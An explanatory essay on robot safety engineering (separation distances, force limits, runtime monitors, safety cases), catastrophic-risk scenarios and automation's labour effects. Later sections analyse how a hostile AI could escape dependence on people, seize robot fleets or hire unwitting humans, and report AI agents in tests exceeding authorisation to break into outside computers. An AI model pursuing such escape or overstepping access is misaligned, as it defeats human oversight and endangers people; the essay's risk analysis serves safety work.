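People sometimes cross the barriers meant to keep them away from robots. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, in 1981. The fence around a robot arm had an interlock that cut the robot's power when someone unhooked the fence. Urada jumped over the fence, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would have switched the robot off. In 1984, an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear up scrap metal, and the back end of a robot crushed him. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

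Both men went in to do a job that the robot couldn't do. Robert Williams did the same at a Ford plant in 1979, when a faulty inventory system forced him to fetch parts by hand and a one-ton transfer vehicle killed him. Robots that work alone all night will still jam and drop things, so people will tend to cross the fence when something has already gone wrong.

Fences also take up space. Agility Robotics has kept its earlier humanoids behind barriers, but its chief business officer says in *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), factories often use a light curtain instead, a row of beams that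 stops the robot when someone crosses it.

### How far away a robot must stay

A robot can do without a fence if it always stops before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification from 2016, gives a formula for the distance needed between the robot and the person. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed the specification and made the formula binding on anyone who follows the standard.

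Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out its terms. For constant speeds, the protective distance is

$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_rT_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The person moves at speed $v_h$ and the robot at $v_r$. The robot takes time $T_r$ to react and $T_s$ to stop, and travels $S_s$ while braking. $C$ is a margin for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are margins for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation must use 1.6 m/s, a walking pace.

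Take a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, with margins of 0.20 metres in total. The distance is

$$0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 \text{ metres}.$$

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of it. The table changes one condition at a time, with all distances in metres.

| Situation | Person moves | Robot reacts | Robot brakes | Margins | Total |
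|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| Reaction takes 0.5 seconds | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 2.13 |
| Robot moves at 2 m/s and brakes equally hard | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.65 |

If a robot's vision system needs half a second to recognise someone, the robot needs about as much extra space as it would if its speed doubled. The last row shows that a robot that leaves enough space to stop for someone walking will still be moving when a runner reaches it.

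Published examples vary widely. Himmelsbach and colleagues get 2.92 metres for an arm moving at 2.5 m/s, which implies that the arm takes a full second to react and stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.24 metres for an arm moving at 5 m/s, but leaves out most of the margins. It also assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds over 5 centimetres. Steady braking in that time would take 25 centimetres, so the 0.24-metre figure looks optimistic.

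Long safety distances make robots stop often, so companies want to shorten them. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that a robot also stops for passing automated carts, and they propose dropping the person's movement from the distance formula when a thermal camera detects nothing warmer than 24 °C. They point out that mistaking a warm cart for a person only wastes time. The opposite mistake would remove the formula's largest term just as someone approached. In their tests, the camera with the wider view couldn't tell an empty room from one with a person 2.5 metres away.

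### Limits on speed and force

Another approach lets the robot touch people, but too weakly to injure them. As *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains, engineers cap the energy that a collision can transfer, and this caps the robot's speed. If part of the body behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$ and tolerates a force $F_{\max}$, it can absorb $F_{\max}^2/2k$. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

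$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r+m_h},$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. With illustrative values of 280 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre and 40 kilograms for a person's chest, the body can absorb about 1.6 joules. A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms could then travel at 0.63 m/s, and a 100-kilogram machine at only 0.33 m/s.

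ISO 10218 now includes limits on contact force for 29 regions of the body. It sets separate limits for a blow, which a person can recoil from, and for clamping, where a hand is stuck between the robot and a table. Whoever installs the robot has to measure the forces. A separate motor controller can enforce a speed limit without any information about the AI's plans, which makes this safeguard fairly robust. It offers little protection when the robot holds a knife or a hot pan, since even a gentle push with either can injure someone.

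Hartmann and colleagues expect that keeping people at a distance will often remain the better choice for faster work. Some companies do this without fences. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a certified arm, which it calls the first of its kind, that senses nearby objects and adjusts its speed, up to a maximum of 10 m/s. The arm reaches 0.9 metres, so designers know how far it can strike. ISO 10218 excludes household products, service robots that interact with the public and applications on mobile platforms, so much of its protection doesn't extend to a robot that moves around a railway station.

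### A simple controller that can take over

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked system that overrides the main controller when the machine nears a safety limit. The classic version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other.

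In one safety design, an advanced controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can fully check, runs the machine most of the time. A baseline controller does something simple that engineers can verify, such as braking. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller before the machine breaks a safety limit.

The clever part is that the decision module doesn't have to judge whether the AI's command is sensible. It only has to predict where the command leads. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe. In state $x$, the module allows a command $u$ only if

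$$f(x,u) \in R,$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the state the machine will have reached by the next check. A machine that starts in $R$ then stays in $R$, because every allowed command leaves it there, and when the module rejects a command, the baseline controller takes over from a state it can handle.

A warehouse cart that travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs one metre to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the cart moves 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to brake once the gap to a shelf falls below 1.2 metres. The cart will then stop short of the shelf even if the AI is following an absurd route.

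This guarantee depends on an accurate prediction, and a wet floor or worn brakes can make the prediction wrong. On a wet floor, the cart might brake at 1 m/s² and need two metres to stop. If the monitor didn't account for the water, the cart would hit the shelf at roughly 1.3 m/s.

Building a verified backup is also difficult for many machines. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance and relies on checks while the system runs. For instance, the backup can generate a sequence of movements that ends in a safe state, and the monitor can test the sequence before it lets the AI continue. This approach can be used on more machines, but the monitor needs a model of the surroundings good enough to predict several steps ahead.

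A monitor should have its own sensors too. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker can spoof lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so that a robot fails to detect obstacles. A monitor that uses the same lidar will also miss them. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking could have acted as a partly independent monitor if Uber had not switched it off.

### Limiting where the machine works and releasing it in stages

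Engineers can also keep the AI away from situations it handles badly by narrowing its operational design domain. Some limits are easy to enforce. A car can compare its position with a map and refuse to enter a motorway, and a timer can keep a floor scrubber parked until a shop closes. But a limit such as "no flooded roads" works only if the car recognises the water, so engineers still depend on the perception they wanted to bypass.

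In a staged release, a machine is allowed to work in more settings as evidence of its safety accumulates. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a plan to move its robots from factories to places where trained staff work, such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, then to places where they meet the public, and eventually to homes. This order makes sense because toddlers at home can't learn to keep away from a robot the way trained warehouse workers can.

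Success at one stage is weaker evidence of safety at the next than it seems. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Even if they had never injured anyone, the calculation used earlier for fatal crashes would show only that injuries happen less often than about once every 22,000 hours, or 11 working years for one person. That limit would apply only to robots behind barriers.

Companies can release software updates gradually, though a small trial easily misses a rare fault. In Waymo's school-bus case, there were 12 known citations in about 14 million miles, or about one per 1.2 million. At that rate, a four-week trial on 5 per cent of the fleet's mileage would have had about a 71 per cent chance of producing no citations.

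### Robots that fall when the power goes

Cutting the power makes most industrial robots safe, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on someone. Agility ran into this problem with an earlier version of Digit, its two-legged robot, which fell over if it lost its connection to an external safety controller the company had added.

Agility then put a safety controller on the robot and added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop helps when software crashes or a radio link drops, but not when the battery or a leg motor fails.

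The company unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. It is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 128.8 kilograms, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, a fall releases about 1,100 joules, some 700 times the 1.6 joules in the chest example. A person would absorb only part of that, but even a hundredth would be far over the limit. The protective distance grows as well, because the robot's whole height becomes part of its stopping distance. If the fall takes a second, the distance in the first example becomes

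$$1.76 + 0.10 + 1.80 + 0.20 = 3.86 \text{ metres}.$$

Digit 5 is designed to avoid this by getting low before anyone is close. It can step aside or stand still when it detects a person, and it sits down if the person comes very near. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Sitting down early is a good idea because a robot that is already low won't fall far if it loses power, but sitting takes time. If it took 1.5 seconds, a walking person would cover 2.4 metres before the robot was down, and at a blind corner they may start closer than that.

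The robot also has to recognise a person as a human, "not a stone pillar", as a speaker from Agility says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*. AI perception therefore partly replaces the fence. The safety controller on the earlier Digit meets performance level d, a reliability grade that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day, that could still mean about seven a year, most of them probably with nobody nearby. The grade doesn't by itself measure how often a neural network mistakes a crouching worker for a box. Agility accepts that it must measure this kind of error and keep monitoring the models after release.

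*Claims Journal* describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines. On flat floors, a buyer can avoid most of the risk of falling by choosing a robot with wheels and a heavy base.

Most existing standards assume a robot that is fixed or stable when it stands still, according to the engineering association IEEE (2025). A new standard, ISO 25785-1, which ISO lists as a committee draft, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Publication is planned for around May 2028, on a 36-month schedule, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

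The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where trained staff and barriers already help. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, retells two incidents from the Wall Street Journal that happened in public places. A humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, kicked a child but caused no serious injury. At a restaurant in California, a service robot began moving uncontrollably, hit a table and sent dishes and food towards the diners. Neither robot fell, and two viral incidents can't establish how often humanoids hurt people. But they suggest that companies are already putting robots among the public before they have solved the easier problem of keeping them safe in industrial workplaces. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory standard for humanoids, but it mainly addresses ethical concerns such as privacy and emotional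 dependence, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

A driverless car that stops for safety may block traffic. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 metres to stop. If the car has stopped in the lane 80 metres past a blind bend, that driver will hit it or swerve. The Waymo that strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge stopped, which is what a simple fallback should make it do, and two other vehicles crashed beside it.

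Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, but the car then has to find the shoulder, judge the gaps in traffic and detect anyone underneath it, which the Cruise taxi in San Francisco failed to do. Simplex depends on a backup that is both simple and safe. On a motorway, the simplest action may be unsafe, and the safe one requires much of the perception that engineers wanted a backup for. A second set of sensors and a second computer would help, but they add cost. Most warehouse robots don't need them because they can safely halt in an aisle.

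### What a monitor can't enforce

A monitor can enforce only the rules its designers managed to write down, and only when it can sense a violation. A laser scanner that sweeps the room at knee height can miss someone lying on the floor. A monitor that checks only speed, force and distance won't stop a robot from putting bleach in the fridge.

A language model that reviews plans, as in LEASH, can catch hazards nobody listed, but engineers can't verify it the way they verify a braking rule. It is better to use both kinds of check.

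The written rule can also be wrong. Uber's software delayed emergency braking for one second because the company's engineers had programmed it to. Verification would have confirmed that the software followed this rule, without showing that the rule was bad.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Somebody has to decide whether the safeguards together are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Agility is building one for its Digit 5 robot. The company's chief technology officer says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that the robot's Nvidia computer is part of the safety case. Agility plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027.

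When a safety argument is written out with its assumptions, a reviewer can find mistakes in it. For example, a company might claim that its night-shift robot won't injure anyone, because the warehouse doors are locked and a scanner stops the robot if someone gets in anyway. The locks fail on one night in 1,000, and the scanner misses one intruder in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one dangerous night in a million, but only if the failures are independent. If a power cut both releases the doors and disables the scanner while the robot runs on its battery, the true figure may be closer to one in 1,000.

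UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for safety cases for autonomous products, which operate without human supervision. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's comparison in Santa Monica, led its drafting. A company has to argue that its product is acceptably safe, address long lists of hazards and common errors, and track measurements after release that would reveal a false assumption. The standard suits products that change with every update because it doesn't prescribe a test course or a number of miles.

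The main objection to UL 4600 is that it sets no fixed level of acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow it and release machines with very different injury rates. A pass mark would be easier for outsiders to check, but nobody yet knows the right test for a household robot, and companies might train their robots to pass it. Companies can also tick off long lists of hazards without thinking carefully about each one.

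Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people preparing a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, when they should look for ways it could be dangerous. In the best-known example, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. A company whose humanoids have worked 65,000 hours behind barriers could easily make the same mistake.

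## Could automated physical work contribute to a catastrophe?

Automated physical work could contribute to a catastrophe, mainly by removing the protection people get from others needing their labour. A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future. Robots would rarely be the only cause, but they could let a hostile AI or a would-be dictator act without needing human labour.

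### Robots that can maintain and build robots

An AI that escaped human control today would still run on chips in buildings that people power, cool and repair. If it killed those people, it would soon stop working too. Robots could end this dependence, according to an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems need people to run power stations, factories and repairs.
2. This need protects people, because a hostile AI can't afford to lose them and they can shut it down.
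3. Robots could eventually do all of this work, including maintaining and building more robots.
4. An AI that controlled enough of these robots could survive without people.

The argument also depends on there being an AI whose goals conflict with people's. Robots would give such an AI the means to act, but they don't make one more likely to exist.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they call rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider how the third premise could come true. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching and listening through their phones and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double physical output, better-run organisations could triple it, and office workers moving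 into manual jobs could double it again. They round the combined increase to about tenfold.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories can make the parts for machines that make other parts, so no single robot has to copy itself. In the third stage, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. Davidson and Hadshar add that people may choose not to go that far.

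If robots in a network of factories can make everything except one kind of bearing, they still need the people who make it. But if the stock of bearings would last eight years, an AI would have that long to learn to make its own. It could therefore risk losing human help somewhat before robots can do every job.

### How fast robots could multiply

If the number of robots doubles every $T$ years, a starting population $N_0$ grows after $t$ years to

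$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/T}.$$

Ten doublings would turn a million robots into about a billion. The latest doubling took six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. They estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it, a doubling might take about a year.

One of the note's methods compares American manufacturing's physical capital with its output. In 2022 the sector used about $5.4 trillion of capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value (the note prints "bn", evidently by mistake), which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four. The other method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. New factories would raise the cost and cheap AI planning would lower it, bringing the estimate to about a year. Yet the appendix puts the initial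 doubling time at "a few years". Ten doublings could take 10 years at one year each, or 30 at three years each.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data, from tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. A version with a single industry shows how the method works. Suppose production uses up a share $a$ of its own output, and each unit of yearly output requires $k$ units of capital. If the industry reinvests everything left over, it grows at the rate

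$$g = \frac{1-a}{k}.$$

With invented values of $a = 0.5$ and $k = 0.7$, output doubles in just under a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. They don't invest more because new factories would have nobody to staff them, a limit that robots would remove.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. The existing economy would need several years for its first doubling because it has few autonomous robots. Doubling electricity generation alone would take about four years. In a later part of his series, *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, he lets production methods adapt and estimates four to eight months per doubling.

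| Assumption | Time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Robots keep growing at the recent pace | 6 years | 60 years |
| "A few years", taken as three | 3 years | 30 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate | 1 year | 10 years |
| The same, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings | 1 year at first | 5.4 years |
| Binder's later estimate | 4 to 8 months | 3.3 to 6.7 years |

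The fourth row reflects the fact that goods tend to become cheaper to make as factories gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect between one and five doublings before the growth rate doubles. With three doublings, the formula gives an infinite number of robots after six years, so something must limit the growth. They consider a doubling time of days or weeks a plausible limit, by analogy with fruit flies and rats.

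All the fast estimates assume AI that can already do the work. Binder assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and accepts that current systems aren't close. The person who reposted an interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), objected that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show how quickly an automated economy could copy itself but not whether anyone will manage to automate the economy.

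### Why growth might be much slower

Production is a chain of tasks, and speeding up most of them helps little if one stays slow. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that such "weak links" restrain the growth explosion. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they project output about 4 per cent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100.

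Binder replies that workers whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold, or about 4.3 doublings, before it runs short of workers. Production could double ten times only if people were needed for no more than about one task in 1,000. Binder thinks engineers will probably have automated the last tasks by then. But the last tasks may be the hardest, such as clearing a jammed label printer when a robot can do the rest of the packing.

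Brooks, a roboticist, doubts that the growth would start so easily. He argues that making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work for the first few dozen customers, partly because supply chains and customer support have to be built. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that current humanoids will not become dexterous despite the enormous sums spent on training them. He still expects many robots to be called "humanoids" in 15 years, but he thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people.

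Sales figures support some of this caution. Deloitte describes annual sales of industrial robots as flat at roughly 500,000 since 2021. Installations passed 600,000 in 2025, but steady annual sales don't produce exponential growth. At 600,000 a year, doubling today's five million robots would take more than eight years, even if none wore out, and the next doubling would take twice as long. A comment on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* also names advanced chip production as a plausible main bottleneck, though the commenter doubts it would prevent fairly fast growth.

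Factories are also large and slow to build, so people should have years to notice an industrial explosion and stop it. This is a serious objection to the idea that an AI could make itself independent by surprise, but it is weaker if people want the robots. On Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, and a country that refused such robots would fall behind one that didn't. Companies would then build the robot economy openly and legally, and an AI would only have to take control of it later.

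### Soldiers and workers who can refuse

People can also lose control to other people. Rulers need soldiers to enforce orders, officials to administer them and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could replace them. If that happened, someone could seize a state without persuading anyone to help, and strikes afterwards would achieve little because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

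Someone plotting a coup wouldn't need to automate a whole army, because a small force can succeed if others don't intervene. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These cases also show that the need for soldiers' consent is sometimes a weak check on coups. Robots would make the most difference in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be.

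Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, are the most direct threat to this check. Militaries had already deployed AI-controlled drones by 2025, but Perlo and colleagues noted that fully autonomous military robots were not yet in wide use in combat. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to turn such weapons against a state:

- The military gives them a command structure that puts one person's orders above the law.
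- A developer builds in a secret loyalty.
- Someone hacks them.
- Someone secretly manufactures a new force.

Of the four, only the last works if the military hasn't already deployed autonomous weapons, and all four need AI far more capable than today's. Competition could still push governments to automate faster. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Automated factories could also arm a small country against a much more populous one.

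A robot soldier might uphold the law better than a human one. It can't fear for its family or take a bribe, and engineers could train it to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. But in a constitutional crisis, it may be unclear which orders are lawful, and generals may not want weapons that make that judgment.

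Soldiers also vary in whether they will obey, and a single refusal can expose a plot. Robots running identical software would lack that variety. Suppose a plot needs 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 obey is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. If 100 robots have the same 5 per cent chance of refusing but all make the same choice, the chance that they all obey is 95 per cent. The true gap is smaller because real soldiers influence one another.

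### Losing influence without a coup

Replacing human workers with AI could remove a check on governments and companies, even if nobody intends it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they can't function without them. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Companies need people as workers and customers. As AI takes over the work, these reasons to serve people weaken. An organisation that keeps employing people on principle risks losing to competitors that use AI instead.

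The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army while ignoring most other people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain comfortable but decide very little, and an extreme one, in which people struggle to get food or energy because machines outbid them for land and electricity.

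Redistribution could prevent the poverty but doesn't fully answer the argument. If a government taxes robot factories and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy then benefits people only as long as the government chooses to make it.

Pensioners are a possible counterexample to this theory. Most neither work nor fight, yet in many democracies they have a great deal of political influence because they vote. Norway also remained a democracy after it became rich from oil. Both cases suggest that institutions can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But neither shows what would happen in a society where almost nobody's labour mattered, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway's government still needs Norwegians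 to staff its hospitals and army.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like this one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism matters a good deal for physical work, because if robots stop improving while they still need help every ten minutes, their owners will still need workers, however good AI becomes at office jobs.

Workers can check the power of those in charge by refusing to work. How much automation weakens that check depends on which jobs are automated as well as how many. Replacing taxi drivers with robots barely weakens it. Replacing dockers, power-station crews or police officers would weaken it more, because a far smaller number of dockers or power-station workers can bring a country to a halt by striking, and police officers can refuse to break up a protest.

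### Turning a whole fleet harmful

A fault in shared software can make many machines fail together, and an attacker could use the same software to take control of them. A takeover could become a catastrophe only if a large number of machines accept commands or updates from one source, the attacker gains control of that source, and the machines can do serious harm before people stop them.

Driverless cars already meet the first condition. Waymo installed its school-bus fix on more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, and someone who controlled that process could presumably install harmful software instead. Perlo and colleagues review research showing that attackers can bypass the safeguards of some commercial four-legged robots and driving assistants, which could let them deliberately cause collisions or detonate explosives. However, tricking one robot doesn't by itself give an attacker control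 of the rest of the fleet.

The total harm depends roughly on

$$N \times h \times t,$$

where $N$ is the number of machines under hostile control, $h$ the harm each does per hour, and $t$ the hours until people stop them. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars could kill many people and paralyse several cities, but they couldn't threaten a nation's survival. A million household robots with four-hour batteries would have up to four million machine-hours before they needed charging. The need for electricity would prevent them from occupying a country for long, but it wouldn't prevent a single terrible afternoon.

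Good engineering can reduce all three quantities. Buying from several suppliers lowers $N$. A speed or force limit in separate hardware lowers $h$, provided no remote update can change it, and a switch that physically disconnects the motors lowers $t$. These protections don't require anyone to foresee the attacker's plan, so they are the best reason to doubt that fleet takeover will become catastrophic. But limiting force and speed also makes machines less useful, because a robot needs enough strength to hurt someone if it is to lift a patient out of bed, and a car needs to go fast enough to kill if it is to use a motorway.

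Releasing software in stages helps less against an attack than against an accident. A fault may show up in the first hundred machines, but an attacker can write code that behaves normally until every machine has it.

### When people can't take the work back

Even without a hostile AI, a society that switched off its machines might find that nobody could do the machines' work. Skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge observed in plant operators. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace. Years before a robot can operate a crane, a young person may reasonably decide not to train as a crane operator.

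The equipment people need to do the work themselves disappears along with their skills. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, and a warehouse built for robots may have no lighting and aisles too narrow for people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar process in general terms, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

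How long would recovery take? Suppose a region needs 10,000 lorry drivers to deliver its food, but only 1,000 people can still drive a lorry. Each can train two others in three months, and the new drivers then become trainers too. Their number triples every three months and passes 10,000 within nine. If only 100 drivers are left, it takes 15 months. The skill comes back quickly in either case, but a region whose food stocks last three weeks can't wait that long. Dependence is catastrophic if

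$$t_{\text{recovery}} > t_{\text{stocks}}$$

for something people can't live without, and if no other region can help.

People have long depended on machines and have mostly been better off for it. Most farmers couldn't go back to ploughing with horses, but few people regard the tractor as a threat to civilisation. But tractors of different makes and ages rarely all stop in the same week, and farmers know how to drive them. Machines that run themselves on shared software would lack both safeguards.

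A government could also pay for a reserve of drivers, as it does with part-time soldiers. No haulage company would pay for one voluntarily if its competitors didn't. If 1,000 of the region's drivers practised regularly and had lorries with manual controls, they could deliver a tenth of the usual load from the first day, which might cover the most urgent food and medicine. Irreversible dependence is therefore the easiest of these dangers to prevent, though a government would have to start before it seemed necessary.

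### An AI could use people as its hands

A shortage of robots offers limited protection, because an AI could pay or persuade people to act for it. In the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe, the first stage consists of people following an AI's instructions. An AI with money could order equipment from one company, rent a building from another and hire a courier to move boxes between them. Each person would do an ordinary job and might never learn what the project was for.

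Some harm needs very little physical work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can break a chain. An AI that wanted to disrupt a country could do so without many robots if a few hired people unknowingly helped it damage something essential.

Human helpers are much less useful to an AI that aims to operate without humanity. They can quit, tell others or go to the police, and they need food and a working society. An AI that killed them would lose the people who repair its hardware. Hired people could help an AI start a catastrophe, but it would need robots to survive one that destroyed human society.

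A human ally could also give an AI access to robots. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would make it easier for the AI to seize power itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI during the coup and couldn't easily use people to control it. Replacing human soldiers with robots would then remove a check on AI as well as on rulers.

### From software agents to machines with motors

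The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, judged in February that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. During tests later that year, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what they were authorised to do and broke into other organisations' computers.

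A robot's planner may use the same kind of model as those agents, so telling the robot to stay in one aisle doesn't reliably keep it there. This doesn't mean robots are about to attack people, because the agents were working with software, where AI is highly skilled, while robots still often fail at simple manual tasks. A fence or a separate speed limiter also works regardless of what the model decides. The more immediate danger is that an agent could break into a fleet operator's computers and send harmful commands to machines whose own software is working properly.

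Machines that an AI had captured would still need recharging within hours and, before long, new batteries, tyres and grippers. People who control the power supply and the spare parts could withhold them until the machines stopped, though cutting off the power might also harm hospitals and homes. This protection is fairly strong today because people still run the power stations and make the parts. It would weaken as robots took over those jobs.

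## What happens to the jobs, pay and safety of physical workers?

Robots have replaced some factory workers, but studies have found effects on total employment ranging from a clear loss in the United States to a gain in Japan. Nearly all of this evidence concerns fixed industrial robots. Machines that could do most physical jobs might affect wages very differently, because displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move to.

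### How automation can raise or lower pay

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In a warehouse, the tasks include unloading lorries, lifting boxes, counting stock and sweeping up spills. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work. But the warehouse's costs fall, so it may handle more goods and need more people for the remaining tasks. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, such as repairing robots.

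The average wage $w$ is the value produced per worker multiplied by the share of that value that goes to workers:

$$w = s \times \frac{Y}{L}.$$

Here $Y$ is the total value that people and machines produce, $L$ is the number of workers, and $s$ is the workers' share of that value. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers $s$ and new tasks always raise it. Wages can therefore rise after automation only if $Y/L$ grows enough to outweigh the smaller share. The figures in the table are invented.

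| Situation | Workers' share | Value per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Automation that saves little | 54% | 105 | 56.7 |
| Automation that saves a lot | 54% | 120 | 64.8 |
| Automation that saves little, plus new tasks | 58% | 105 | 60.9 |

A robot that is only slightly cheaper than a worker still takes over her task, but it saves too little money to create much work elsewhere. A mediocre robot can therefore be worse for wages than an excellent one. Acemoglu and Restrepo think employment grew more slowly over about three decades for a similar reason. Automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity grew less.

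### Helping a worker or replacing her

A powered lift might let a worker move 30 pallets an hour instead of ten. The warehouse still needs her for every pallet, and each hour of her work now produces more, so her employer can afford to pay her more. But assistive tools can also eliminate jobs. If the warehouse has no extra pallets to move, one worker with a lift can do the work that used to take three. The warehouse will need as many workers as before only if the lower cost brings in three times as much business.

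Under full delegation, extra business doesn't bring the job back, because the warehouse buys another robot when it has more pallets to move. It may hire more people for related tasks, such as driving the delivery vans, until machines take over those as well. The robot also limits what a person can earn by moving pallets, because few employers will pay someone $25 an hour for work a robot does for $5.

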